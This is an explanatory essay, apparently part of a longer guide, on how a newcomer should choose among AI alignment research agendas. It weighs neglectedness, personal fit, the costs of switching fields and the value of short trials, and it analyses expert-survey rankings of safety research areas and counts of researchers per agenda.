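The calculation depends on the weights, which are hard to estimate. Cotton-Barratt shows how it could work for medicine. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% of extra resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. Alignment has no agreed measure of progress like healthy life expectancy, so two people can look at the same headcounts and disagree about what is neglected. Someone who gives the larger agenda a weight of 9 instead of 3 will think headcounts of 90 and 10 are exactly right.

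The shape of the returns curve matters just as much. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. If value follows w√n, the ideal numbers are proportional to the square of the weights. Weights of 3 and 1 then make 90 and 10 the ideal split, so the smaller agenda is not neglected. Alignment is a young field, so the square-root pattern may apply to it. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, objects more generally that we cannot directly infer what the next dollar would achieve from the resources already invested in a problem, because returns curves differ in scale and shape.

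A low headcount can also be evidence against an agenda. If all researchers were well informed, shared the same aims and went wherever they could add most, one more researcher would add the same value on every agenda that already had people, and less on any agenda that had none. Real researchers are less informed and less flexible than that, but some of them have probably looked at the smaller agenda and decided against it. In the example with 90 and 10 researchers, if a newcomer therefore cuts her estimate of the smaller agenda's weight from 1 to a third, its advantage disappears.

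She can trust neglect more as a reason to choose an area when its cause is unrelated to the quality of the work. For example, Open Philanthropy said its 2025 list leaned towards areas its own grant evaluators knew, so other areas may have been left out for that reason. A promising method might also attract few people because it requires unusual training. If the only explanation she can find is that experienced researchers tried the idea and gave up, she should ask them why before she joins.

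Some agendas may have too few people for one more to help. Feng explains that the usual case for neglected work assumes diminishing returns. If an agenda needs 20 people before it produces anything useful and has 10, an eleventh achieves nothing unless nine more follow. The logarithmic formula also fails for an agenda that nobody works on, because it makes the first researcher infinitely valuable.

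The first people to work on a problem face extra difficulties. *A cause can be too neglected*, an EA Forum post about choosing causes, describes how its author once saw the lack of work on problems such as the welfare of baitfish as an advantage, but later saw it as a disadvantage too. Newcomers to such a problem have no mentors or earlier results to build on, and they have to persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of. The author considers this a minor objection and thinks the value of finding out whether the new cause is promising can outweigh it. A commenter suggested that existing expertise in animal welfare would carry over and reduce the difficulties. The mathematician could likewise apply her training in proof to a new theory, but she would still lack a supervisor who knew which approaches had already failed.

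Another commenter pointed out that the answer depends on how much one can invest. Set-up costs may use up a small investment, while a large one covers them and earns much better returns. A funder who can pay ten people to start together may therefore be right to fund an agenda that each of them would be wrong to pursue alone.

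## How much should personal fit count against an agenda's importance?

To use the break-even ratios above, the mathematician has to estimate how much the work on each agenda is worth and how good she would be at it. Advisers disagree about which should come first. Some tell newcomers to find out what they do best and worry less about rankings. Others tell them to start with the most important work and leave it only for a good reason.

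### Fit first

Ngo puts fit first because he thinks the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one outweighs most other differences in impact between two AI safety jobs. Fit isn't his only criterion, though. He lists scalable oversight, interpretability and theory among the lines of alignment research he finds most promising, and he names others that he thinks newcomers overrate. Someone who followed all of his advice would first rule out the weak agendas and then choose among the rest by fit.

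Alex Lawsen, who managed the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, said in a podcast interview that people misuse the charity's list when they see technical AI safety research at the top and conclude that they have to do it. People are good at different things. Lawsen said the conclusion might make sense if they differed only in overall ability, because a community could then put its best people in the best job until it was full, and the next best people in the next job.

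Lawsen sees the same mistake within technical safety. Someone who writes good code very quickly may decide that the real value lies in working out the whole problem from first principles, and so try to become a philosopher instead of an engineer. He thinks it extremely unlikely that such a person would be equally good at both. He adds that technical AI safety already attracts many people who are fairly good at mathematics and programming, but is short of people who are excellent at one particular kind of work.

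This could discourage anyone who doubts they are excellent at anything. Lawsen answers that a great fit takes unusual interest and motivation as well as ability, so a person can be a poor fit for one role and a great fit for another.

### Importance first

*(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) argues the opposite. It claims that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, and that people rarely know whether they could be very good at something until they try it. People should therefore rank careers by how much good they could do in each if they turned out to be very good at it, then work down the list, moving on only when they have good evidence of a bad fit. The post ranks technical alignment research first.

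The post argues that if technical research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, increasing the total amount of technical research by 0.01% does more good than increasing the total amount of policy work by 0.1%. So someone who is much better at policy analysis than at research could still do more good in research.

The post also describes how newcomers misuse comparative advantage. Many alignment researchers seem cleverer than them, so they decide that their own comparative advantage must lie elsewhere. Sometimes the only difference is vocabulary they could learn in a couple of weeks.

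In May 2023, less than a year later, tlevin withdrew the conclusion but kept much of the reasoning. tlevin now thought that governance looked more tractable than before and alignment research less so, and that most people early in their careers should work on governance unless they had outstanding research talent or a very strong fit for something else. Someone who had correctly followed the method and spent the intervening months retraining for alignment research would have ended up in a career that tlevin now considered wrong for most people. Choosing by importance exposes a person to every change in the ranking. Estimates of fit also change, but not at the same time for everyone who has read the same post.

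Some alignment researchers put importance first for a different reason. An agenda may turn out to be irrelevant to the systems that eventually matter, which would make even brilliant work on it worthless. Middling work on a relevant agenda would still have some value, and retraining for it might be easier than expected. On this view, the mathematician should work out for herself how AI could go wrong and drop any agenda that isn't relevant, however well it suits her.

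Research can become irrelevant by being too concrete or too abstract. An interpretability researcher might keep cataloguing the parts of one language model long after the work has stopped revealing anything about other models. A theorist might develop an account of algorithms so general that it never connects with a real system. Here too, which agendas are too concrete or too abstract depends on the AI systems a person expects. Someone who thinks today's language models are close to being dangerous will probably find the theorist's account too remote.

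A common reply is that people this uncertain can't identify one best agenda, but can identify a good way to divide the field's effort among several. On this view, a researcher with no particular strengths should work on whichever agenda is furthest below its share. In practice, researchers should also consider what they like and do well, because it could greatly affect their productivity. People who put relevance first generally accept that fit can help to choose between plausible agendas, and people who stress fit accept that it should not be the only consideration.

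Any agenda, even a popular one, could turn out to be irrelevant, so the mathematician has to compare probabilities. Suppose she gives interpretability a 40% chance of mattering and theory a 10% chance, and thinks they would be equally valuable if they did matter. She should then choose theory if she would be more than four times as productive there. The 10% already accounts for the risk that her work on theory will be worthless.

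### Which varies more?

We can write the good she would do on an agenda as:

impact = value of one more unit of work on the agenda × her productivity there

Suppose she would produce 1 unit of work a year in interpretability and 4 in theory. The table shows what she should do under two views of the agendas.

| Her view of the agendas | Interpretability | Theory | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
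| Similar in value | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Theory |
| Very different in value | 20 × 1 = 20 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Interpretability |

Her abilities are the same in both rows. In the first, she is four times as productive on one agenda as on the other, while the agendas' values differ by a factor of only 1.5, so her choice should depend on fit. In the second, the values differ by a factor of ten, which outweighs the difference in her productivity, so her choice should depend on importance. Ngo and Lawsen in effect argue that most real choices resemble the first row, while tlevin in effect argues that many resemble the second.

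Which row is more realistic depends on how researchers are already divided among agendas. If they are divided well, one more researcher adds the same value on every agenda, so fit alone should decide where a newcomer goes, even though some agendas would be far more important than others. Importance should override fit only to the extent that important agendas are short of people.

The mathematician should also allow for errors in both estimates. Suppose she believes that one more unit of work is worth ten times as much in interpretability as in theory, but that she would be four times as productive in theory. These figures favour interpretability by 10 to 4. But if only half the variation in her estimates of importance reflects real differences between agendas, she should shrink the tenfold difference to about √10, or 3.2. If 90% of the variation in her estimates of fit is real, the fourfold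 difference shrinks only to 4^0.9, or 3.5, which puts theory slightly ahead.

This calculation assumes that she had no reason to favour either agenda before making the estimates, and that her errors are symmetrical when measured as ratios. If she has never tried theory and her estimate of her fit is also only half reliable, the fourfold difference in fit shrinks to twofold, and the calculation favours interpretability instead. Someone with a long record in one kind of work therefore has more reason to rely on fit than someone who has just finished a degree.

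### How much does fit vary, and can anyone predict it?

People disagree about fit partly because they disagree about how unequal researchers are. According to tlevin, some people in the field think alignment needs a handful of exceptional minds to change its whole approach, and that merely very good people would get in the way. If so, even someone in the top 1% would be nearly useless. Others, including people at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic, think very good people make important contributions through engineering, interpretability or labelling data. If they are right, the differences between good candidates matter much less.

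Both groups could be right about different agendas. Ngo thinks success is very unevenly distributed throughout alignment research, and even more so in theoretical work, which he says seems to require exceptional mathematics, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical judgement. The mathematician may have only the first of these. She might achieve far more in theoretical work than in interpretability, or nothing at all, and most of the expected value of choosing theoretical work comes from a small chance that she is exceptional.

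Large differences in fit are useful to a researcher only if she can see them before she commits herself. Evidence from doctoral students suggests that the usual signs of fit are weak. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. An extra point on the four-point grade scale was associated with an increase of about 14 percentage points in the chance of admission, which averaged 15%. But among the 4,862 enrolled students in the fullest analysis, grades, test scores and the rank of a student's undergraduate university did not significantly predict how quickly they finished. Students who already had a master's degree did graduate faster, at a rate about 19% higher.

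Ability may matter in research despite these results. The university had already rejected most applicants with low grades, which makes grades look less informative than they are, and the figures are consistent with a moderate effect. Finishing a doctorate is also a crude measure of a researcher. But the results do suggest caution about using test scores to rule people in or out. The tlevin post proposes that anyone who studied reasonably hard for the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, and still scored below 700 should probably not try technical alignment research, though it calls this an imperfect guide.

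Experts can learn things from a specific proposal that aren't in the applicant's record. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a study of more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects whose review scores were one standard deviation worse later had 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. The relationship persisted after controlling for the applicant's publication record, earlier grants and institution. So the mathematician may learn something beyond her academic record if she asks several theorists to criticise a written research plan. The effects are small, though, compared with the fourfold difference in productivity in the example.

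### What does it cost to change direction?

The argument for putting importance first is stronger if people can retrain easily, but established scientists usually can't. Hill and colleagues found a "pivot penalty", in which researchers who move away from their previous work publish less successfully and are cited less. Their results support the explanation that a researcher's expertise, reputation and professional contacts are tied to the old field.

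Some of the penalty may be due to the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, according to The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of that work. If the benefits of a move take many years to appear, for example, an early citation count will miss them. The reviewer praised the breadth of the method and the strength of the data, but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention.

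*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how much funding it would take to persuade scientists to change topic. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for research on a narrow subject, such as childhood brain tumours. Myers compared the text of these calls with the earlier publications of scientists who could have applied, and recorded who did. The data covered about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in roughly one of every 1,800. Myers estimated how much the size of the fund and the similarity of the topic each affected the chance of applying, and used this to work out how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic.

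According to the paper's online appendix, scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected funding before they would take on a project one standard deviation further from their past work. That is quite a small move. A virologist who last tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would move about that much further by next testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV instead of a dengue vaccine in monkeys. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the increase as an extra $1 million a year. In a later summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change 30% of their research, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants.

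Similarity to a call mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and more of their work was on the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

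The price scientists demand to change topics doesn't measure how much output they lose by moving. Some may refuse a new topic because they like the old one or would have to replace equipment that often costs more than $100,000 per piece. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra expense.

Newcomers seem to face a smaller penalty for changing field. In the data from Xiang and colleagues, 38.5% of applicants wanted to do a doctorate outside the field of their previous degree. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other characteristics, an average change of field was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission (0.8 percentage points), about the same as the effect of a grade average 0.06 points lower. Students who changed field also had a 10.7% lower graduation rate at any given time. But they had about as many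 publications and citations as the others, and were no more or less likely to be among the most cited fifth of their cohort.

So changing field before building a career may slow people down more than it lowers the quality of their work. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the university may have admitted only the most promising applicants who wanted to change field, and their publication records cover only their early careers. Having a referee who had published in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty, although in the main analysis this could have been due to chance. The mathematician might therefore make a move easier by first working with someone in the field she wants to join.

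A young field such as alignment also differs from biomedicine and from an ordinary doctoral programme in how hard it is to change direction. The mathematician has no laboratory to re-equip, only a short publication record to leave behind, and fewer established results to learn. Ngo says that mathematicians and physicists often overestimate how much theory they need before starting deep learning research, and that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin. But a doctoral student who changes field usually gets courses and a supervisor, while Ngo thinks alignment is short of mentors. The time lost could also matter more in alignment if powerful AI systems arrive within a few years.

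Moving to theory is the smaller change for the mathematician because it uses her existing training. The evidence on switching therefore slightly favours theory, though less than it would if she had spent twenty years proving theorems.

### What can a short trial show?

Since grades and test scores reveal so little, both sides recommend trying the work. tlevin suggests giving technical alignment research a few months, and stopping sooner if it proves boring and miserable. An appendix by Aaron Scher, who calls himself highly non-expert, starts with at least six hours of looking for solutions to a well-known open problem, how to get an AI system to report what it knows when its users can't check the answer. If these are among the worst six hours of the week, alignment research may be the wrong choice. Anyone who enjoys them then studies the basics for 20 to 150 hours and summarises existing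 research for a wider audience before attempting original work. Scher's plan is only one possible test, and according to a note to the post, some people dislike this problem but enjoy other parts of alignment.

Many people test their personal fit in ways that they cannot learn from, which Lawsen calls not trying hard enough to fail. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, recalled taking a research job partly to find out whether she could excel at it. She kept her early drafts from colleagues and delayed publishing, so nobody had much chance to tell her that the work was poor. Someone who puts in enough effort and hides the early stages can almost always produce something acceptable, but never learns whether another kind of work would have suited them better. Lawsen advises trying as hard as possible, setting a high standard for success and letting other people judge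 the result. He particularly recommends outside opinions to people who rarely feel that they are doing well.

In interpretability, the mathematician could learn a lot within three months by reproducing a published result and comparing her progress with that of others who had done the same. In theoretical work, she might learn in three months whether she enjoys it and can prove things about the definitions she has chosen. She probably wouldn't learn whether the definitions are the right ones, because the test of that may be years away. The signs of fit that Lawsen mentions, such as enjoying the work and moving quickly, are also easier to notice where results come quickly, so a series of short trials may steer people away from slow agendas.

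To estimate what an imperfect trial is worth, suppose the mathematician thinks she has a 20% chance of being an exceptional theorist, who would do 10 units of good, and an 80% chance of doing only 1 unit. Theory would then do 2.8 units of good on average. Interpretability would reliably do 4, so without a trial she should choose it.

Now suppose that 80% of exceptional theorists would pass a three-month trial, as would 30% of the others. If she passes, her chance of being exceptional rises from 20% to 40% and theory is worth 4.6, so she should switch. Because she has a 40% chance of passing, and passing makes her 0.6 better off, the trial is worth 0.24, or 6% of what she would otherwise achieve. A more accurate trial, with pass rates of 90% and 10%, would be worth 0.84, or 21%.

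These gains must be weighed against the delay. tlevin guessed that delaying a policy career by a year reduces a person's lifetime impact by 10% to 20%, assuming that transformative AI arrives in about 20 years and that most of the person's influence comes just before it. Benjamin Todd replied that for most people 20 years is only a median estimate, so they might have many more productive years after that. In his model, AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and productivity grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level. A year's delay then reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%, so it would be worth taking a year to find a path about 7% better.

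If a three-month delay loses a quarter as much as a year's delay, the loss is about 1.7% on Todd's estimate and 5% on tlevin's highest. Even the less accurate trial gains 6%, so the mathematician should run it. She should not run it if it took a full year and were no more accurate, because on Todd's estimate she would lose 6.6%. A slow agenda therefore makes a trial less valuable in two ways, because the result is less reliable and a more reliable one takes longer to get.

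She can make a trial of theoretical work more informative by choosing a task that somebody else can judge. For example, she could ask a theorist for a problem that has been solved but not published, and compare her attempt with the answer. Or she could write down what she expects to have proved after three months, and ask someone sceptical of the agenda whether that result would matter. A supervisor can then tell her how she compares with other beginners. None of this will show whether the agenda is worth pursuing, so she still needs to judge that separately.

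### When AI agents do part of the work

AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and running code, could change which skills make someone a good fit. Suppose an average interpretability researcher spends four days coding an experiment and one day choosing it and interpreting the results, and an agent then cuts the coding time by 90%.

| | Average researcher | Codes twice as fast | Chooses and interprets twice as fast |
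|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 5 days | 3 days | 4.5 days |
| With the agent | 1.4 days | 1.2 days | 0.9 days |

Before the agent arrives, the fast coder completes 67% more experiments than the average researcher, and the person with quicker judgement completes 11% more. Afterwards, the fast coder is 17% ahead of the average and the person with quicker judgement is 56% ahead. Tools that help slower programmers more than fast ones reduce the advantage of being fast. Lawsen made a similar point in passing when he imagined a programmer so fast that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, sped up everyone but him.

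How far this goes depends on what the agents can do. If they also become good at choosing and interpreting experiments, the scarce human skills may be deciding which problems matter and noticing when a plausible result is wrong. The same could happen in theoretical work. An agent that proves theorems would make the mathematician's skill at proof less valuable, but she would still have to decide what is worth proving, which may be most of the difficulty in a new theory of self-modifying systems.

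AI agents could also change the value of each agenda. If they do best on work a computer can check, they may add much effort to agendas with quick experiments, and diminishing returns would then lower the value of one more human there. A newcomer testing her fit should use the tools she would use in the job, since a trial without them would partly measure skills she may no longer need.

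## How far can rankings of alignment agendas be trusted?

The mathematician could take her estimates of each agenda's value from people who know the field better. O'Brien and colleagues ran the first survey to score and rank a long list of technical research areas. The closest match to her own idea, research on agents that reason about themselves, came 59th out of 76. Detailed analysis of a model's internal circuits, a large part of interpretability, came 60th. She needs to know how the survey produced these rankings before she draws conclusions from them.

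### How the survey worked

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research into 105 areas in 20 categories. They based the list on a 2024 review of language model safety by Usman Anwar and colleagues, and revised it after consulting about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers, mainly the first authors of important papers in each area, and 53 (about 10%) replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profit organisations.

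Respondents picked the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them, about ten areas each. They used a five-point scale, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", to respond to two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving an area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's score is the product of its two averages:

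promise = average importance × average tractability

O'Brien and colleagues scored areas out of a possible 25 and left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. This removed every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. It also removed tests of how well AI can do AI research. An area missing from the ranking may therefore be a good one that too few respondents knew about.

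| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
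| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 32 | Debate between AI systems | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (agents as part of their own environment) | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis (tracing a model's internal computations) | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
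| 76 | Analysis of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Evaluations and monitoring ranked highest, and general theories of why neural networks learn took the bottom three places. Interpretability areas were spread across the ranking. Validating and applying interpretability methods came 13th, getting a model to reveal what it knows came 39th, and studying how a model's internal structure develops during training came 50th. The seven interpretability areas had an average score of 13.5, close to the average of 13.7 for all 76 areas.

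The six areas under theoretical foundations did worse, averaging 10.7, and the best of them, designing provably safe AI systems, ranked 45th. This gives the mathematician some reason for concern, because the raters had chosen theory as a subject they knew. But if the interpretability job consists of tracing circuits, the ranking gives her no reason to prefer it to her own idea.

### What the score leaves out

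The survey had no question about how many people or how much money each area already had. The tractability question concerned *additional* money, so some respondents may have given crowded areas lower scores, but the score does not measure neglectedness. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless conclude that evaluations of dangerous capabilities are underfunded. Their evidence is thin. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured this work wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle.

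The score also doesn't measure how well a particular reader suits the work. Its two-year horizon is more useful to a funder than to someone choosing a career, since the mathematician might spend two years just learning the subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage slow or expensive research. Controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, tied for third in importance but ranked 44th overall because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

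Multiplying the averages also penalises areas that divide opinion. Suppose half the raters give an area 5 on both questions and the other half give it 1 on both. Both averages are 3, so its promise is 9. Multiplying each rater's two scores before averaging gives 25 for the first group and 1 for the second, for an average of 13. If she thought each group equally likely to be right, 13 would be the fairer score.

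The scale also does not measure how much better one area is than another. An area that would prevent ten times as much harm as one rated 4 can score at most 5. The choice between fit and importance depends heavily on whether agendas differ in value by a factor of 1.5 or 10, and promise scores cannot show which is true.

### Lists that set priorities without ranking them

Other groups have published research priorities without ranking them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A committee that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell drafted the document from existing reviews and research agendas, then revised it over several rounds of comments. Its three research areas are assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

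A list like this is useful for checking whether an agenda has wide support. It is less useful for choosing between agendas, because the easiest way to get 100 people to agree on a list is to include what each of them cares about. The list could also leave out an unusual idea with a few strong supporters, because the drafters aimed for broad consensus.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more selective, though it still has no numerical ranking. Its contributors, more than 100 people from 13 countries, called three priorities critical after the previous year's developments: growing misuse, powerful models that anyone can download, and systems that can undermine oversight. They also made society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse a fourth main research area. In 2025 it had been a subsection of the area on control.

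The survey and both Singapore documents favour testing models for dangerous capabilities and monitoring AI agents. The 2026 document also calls for tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, which resembles the survey's sixth-ranked area. The survey and the 2026 document differ most clearly on removing dangerous knowledge from models, or "unlearning". The 2026 document lists it as an urgent direction for downloadable models, but the area that covers it ranked 67th in the survey. The threat may have grown since early 2025, or the four or five people who rated that area may have been unusually pessimistic.

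Agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. The survey and the 2025 Consensus both drew on Anwar's review, and Buck Shlegeris and Nouha Dziri, whom O'Brien and colleagues thank for their help, also contributed to the Consensus. Any group that invites people partly for their views and has them read the same arguments before asking their opinion will tend to find agreement.

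*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to Noetel's summary, dangerous capabilities were among the five risks that the experts expected to cause the most severe harm within five years. This fits the enthusiasm in the survey for testing such capabilities. To turn a ranking of risks into a ranking of agendas, however, the mathematician would still have to estimate how much each agenda reduces each risk.

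### Why do experts disagree?

Experts who agree completely about the quality of the research can still rank agendas differently because they have different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose a theoretical agenda would be worth 10 units if it had at least 15 years to mature and nothing otherwise, while evaluations would be worth 4 units either way. An expert who sees a 30% chance of having 15 years values theory at 3 units and prefers evaluations, while one who sees a 60% chance values theory at 6 and prefers it.

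Experts also disagree about whether current methods will lead to the systems that matter most. Someone who expects dangerous AI to have a different design from today's language models may doubt that interpretability tools will transfer to it, and so rate a general theory of agency more highly. O'Brien and colleagues built their list mainly around language models, so their ranking depends partly on the assumption that current methods will lead to the most important systems.

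Finally, experts worry about different harms. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three things people mean by alignment: systems that do their tasks reliably, systems whose use doesn't worsen social problems, and advanced systems that don't take control from humans. These aims can conflict. An expert worried about misinformation may want language models to invent fewer facts, while one worried about an AI takeover may object that a more accurate model is also more capable, and so more dangerous if its goals are wrong. They could then disagree about whether the same project has positive or negative value.

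An average can hide such splits. O'Brien and colleagues report that seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, with an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of seven whole-number ratings fit those figures: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. So four or five people thought the area important and the rest thought it unimportant. All seven had chosen interpretability as a subject they knew about. The mathematician would learn more from finding out why they disagreed and which side shares her expectations about AI than from the average.

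Raters agreed much more about detecting hidden capabilities. Scores from the 16 people who rated it had a variance of 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability, the lowest combined variance reported in the survey.

### How much of a lead is noise?

Even if the experts had no deep disagreements, a ranking from a few imprecise ratings would contain errors. The top area in the survey got its perfect importance score from three people. If one more person had rated its importance 3, its promise score would have dropped from 21.25 to 19.13, and it would have tied for fourth.

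The error in a promise score can be estimated from the number of raters and how much they disagreed. For feature and circuit analysis, the standard error is about 2.9 points if errors in the two averages are independent. Raising or lowering its score by that much would rank it as high as 40th or as low as 73rd. For detecting hidden capabilities, the standard error is 0.8 points, which would rank it between 5th and 10th.

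The highest-rated agenda is likely to be overrated, because an agenda can come first through merit, rating errors in its favor, or both. Suppose there are ten agendas, and their true values and the errors in their ratings are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest rating averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2. Half the variance in ratings comes from error, so the true value of the top-rated agenda averages half of that, or 1.1, compared with 1.5 for the agenda that is actually best.

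| Place in the ranking | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2nd | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 3rd | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5th | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10th | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Following the ranking captures about 70% of the possible gain, while choosing at random would give an average of 0. The ranking is much better at separating the top agendas from the bottom ones than at separating agendas ranked next to each other.

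For much of the survey, a reasonable guess is that real differences and error each account for half the variance in promise scores. The 76 scores have a standard deviation of about 3.6. If four people rate an area and typically differ by one point on each question, the standard error of its promise score is about 2.6, which would account for roughly half the variance. The next table assumes an equal split and shows how much to believe a lead of a given size.

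| Lead in promise | Expected real lead | Chance that the higher-rated area is really better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 69% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 10 | 5 | 98% |

The first area leads the second by about one point, which makes their order little more reliable than a coin toss. Embedded agency's 0.1-point lead over circuit analysis is meaningless. A modest difference in a researcher's fit, or in how many people already work on each agenda, should outweigh a lead of a point or two. A lead of five points is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show how much more good the higher-rated area would do.

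These percentages are probably too high. They account for the chance that the four people asked were unrepresentative, but not for mistakes that most experts share. Different people also rated different areas, so one group of lenient raters could raise the scores of a whole category. All six areas on interactions between multiple AI agents ranked in the top 18, and each had at most seven raters.

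A larger survey would remove only part of the error. Suppose half of the error variance in the ten-agenda example comes from mistakes that all experts share, and the other half from differences between four raters. With 100 raters, the second half nearly disappears, but the true value of the top-rated agenda rises only from 1.1 to about 1.25.

Rankings also go out of date, as tlevin's did in less than a year. O'Brien and colleagues closed their survey in March 2025 and warned that it did not cover problems raised by newer reasoning models, which reason step by step before answering. Some interpretability researchers have changed direction since then.

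### Is a newcomer's own judgement any better?

A newcomer will still usually do better by following a ranking than by trusting her own opinion of the agendas. In the ten-agenda example, suppose her errors are twice as large as those in the ranking. The agenda she rates highest will have an average true value of 0.7, compared with 1.1 for the agenda ranked first.

Combining the ranking with her own opinion is slightly better than using either alone. Her errors are twice as large as the ranking's, so the best method gives the ranking four times the weight of her opinion. The agenda she picks is then worth about 1.15 on average. Her opinion adds only 0.05, assuming her mistakes are independent of the experts'. If she formed her views by reading the same experts, it may add nothing.

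She is better placed to judge her own fit, which no published ranking covers. Suppose her fit varies between agendas as much as their value does, and the two count equally. If she chooses the agenda that suits her best from the top three in the ranking, its value averages 0.75. Her fit for it averages 0.85 if she judges fit perfectly, or 0.6 if half the variation in her estimates is error. The total is between 1.35 and 1.6, compared with 1.1 if she takes the top-ranked agenda regardless of fit.

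The survey is harder to apply to the mathematician's own idea. The 11 people who rated embedded agency were rating the whole area and never saw her proposal, which could be much better or worse than typical work there. Their low average is a reasonable starting point, and she should want specific evidence before departing from it, such as a favourable opinion from a theorist who has read the proposal and has no stake in it.

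## Where do alignment researchers work, and are too many in interpretability?

The mathematician needs to know where people work before she can call one agenda crowded and another neglected, but the expert survey didn't cover this. Nobody keeps an official register. The public counts measure different things, and their estimates of interpretability's share range from a tenth to a third of the field. Agent foundations is tiny in all of them.

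### Counting people

A public list of organisations doing technical AI safety research, compiled in September 2025, included about 620 active full-time equivalents (FTEs), roughly twice the compiler's estimate for 2022. The list puts each organisation in a single category, and the table shows totals for some of these categories.

| Category | FTEs | Share of 620 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 34% |
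| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 13% |
| Control | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |

The interpretability figure depends on how people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are classified. It includes all 40 people listed for Anthropic, although the company also does other alignment research. It excludes all 30 people listed for Google DeepMind, who are counted as miscellaneous even though the company has a well-known interpretability team. If half of Anthropic's people and a third of Google DeepMind's worked on interpretability, the total would be 112, or 18%.

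The compiler found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The resulting list contains some errors. For example, Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

Commenters raised a larger problem. The list covers people at AI safety organisations rather than people doing AI safety research. An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that many university researchers work on safety without using the label, and that Chinese groups were notably missing. The same commenter put the centre's technical staff at about 18, while the list had 10. The compiler accepted that the list was only a proxy for the size of the field, and gave the example of a language model researcher who spends half the week on alignment but isn't listed. These gaps make the total too low, but they could make interpretability's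 share look too high or too low.

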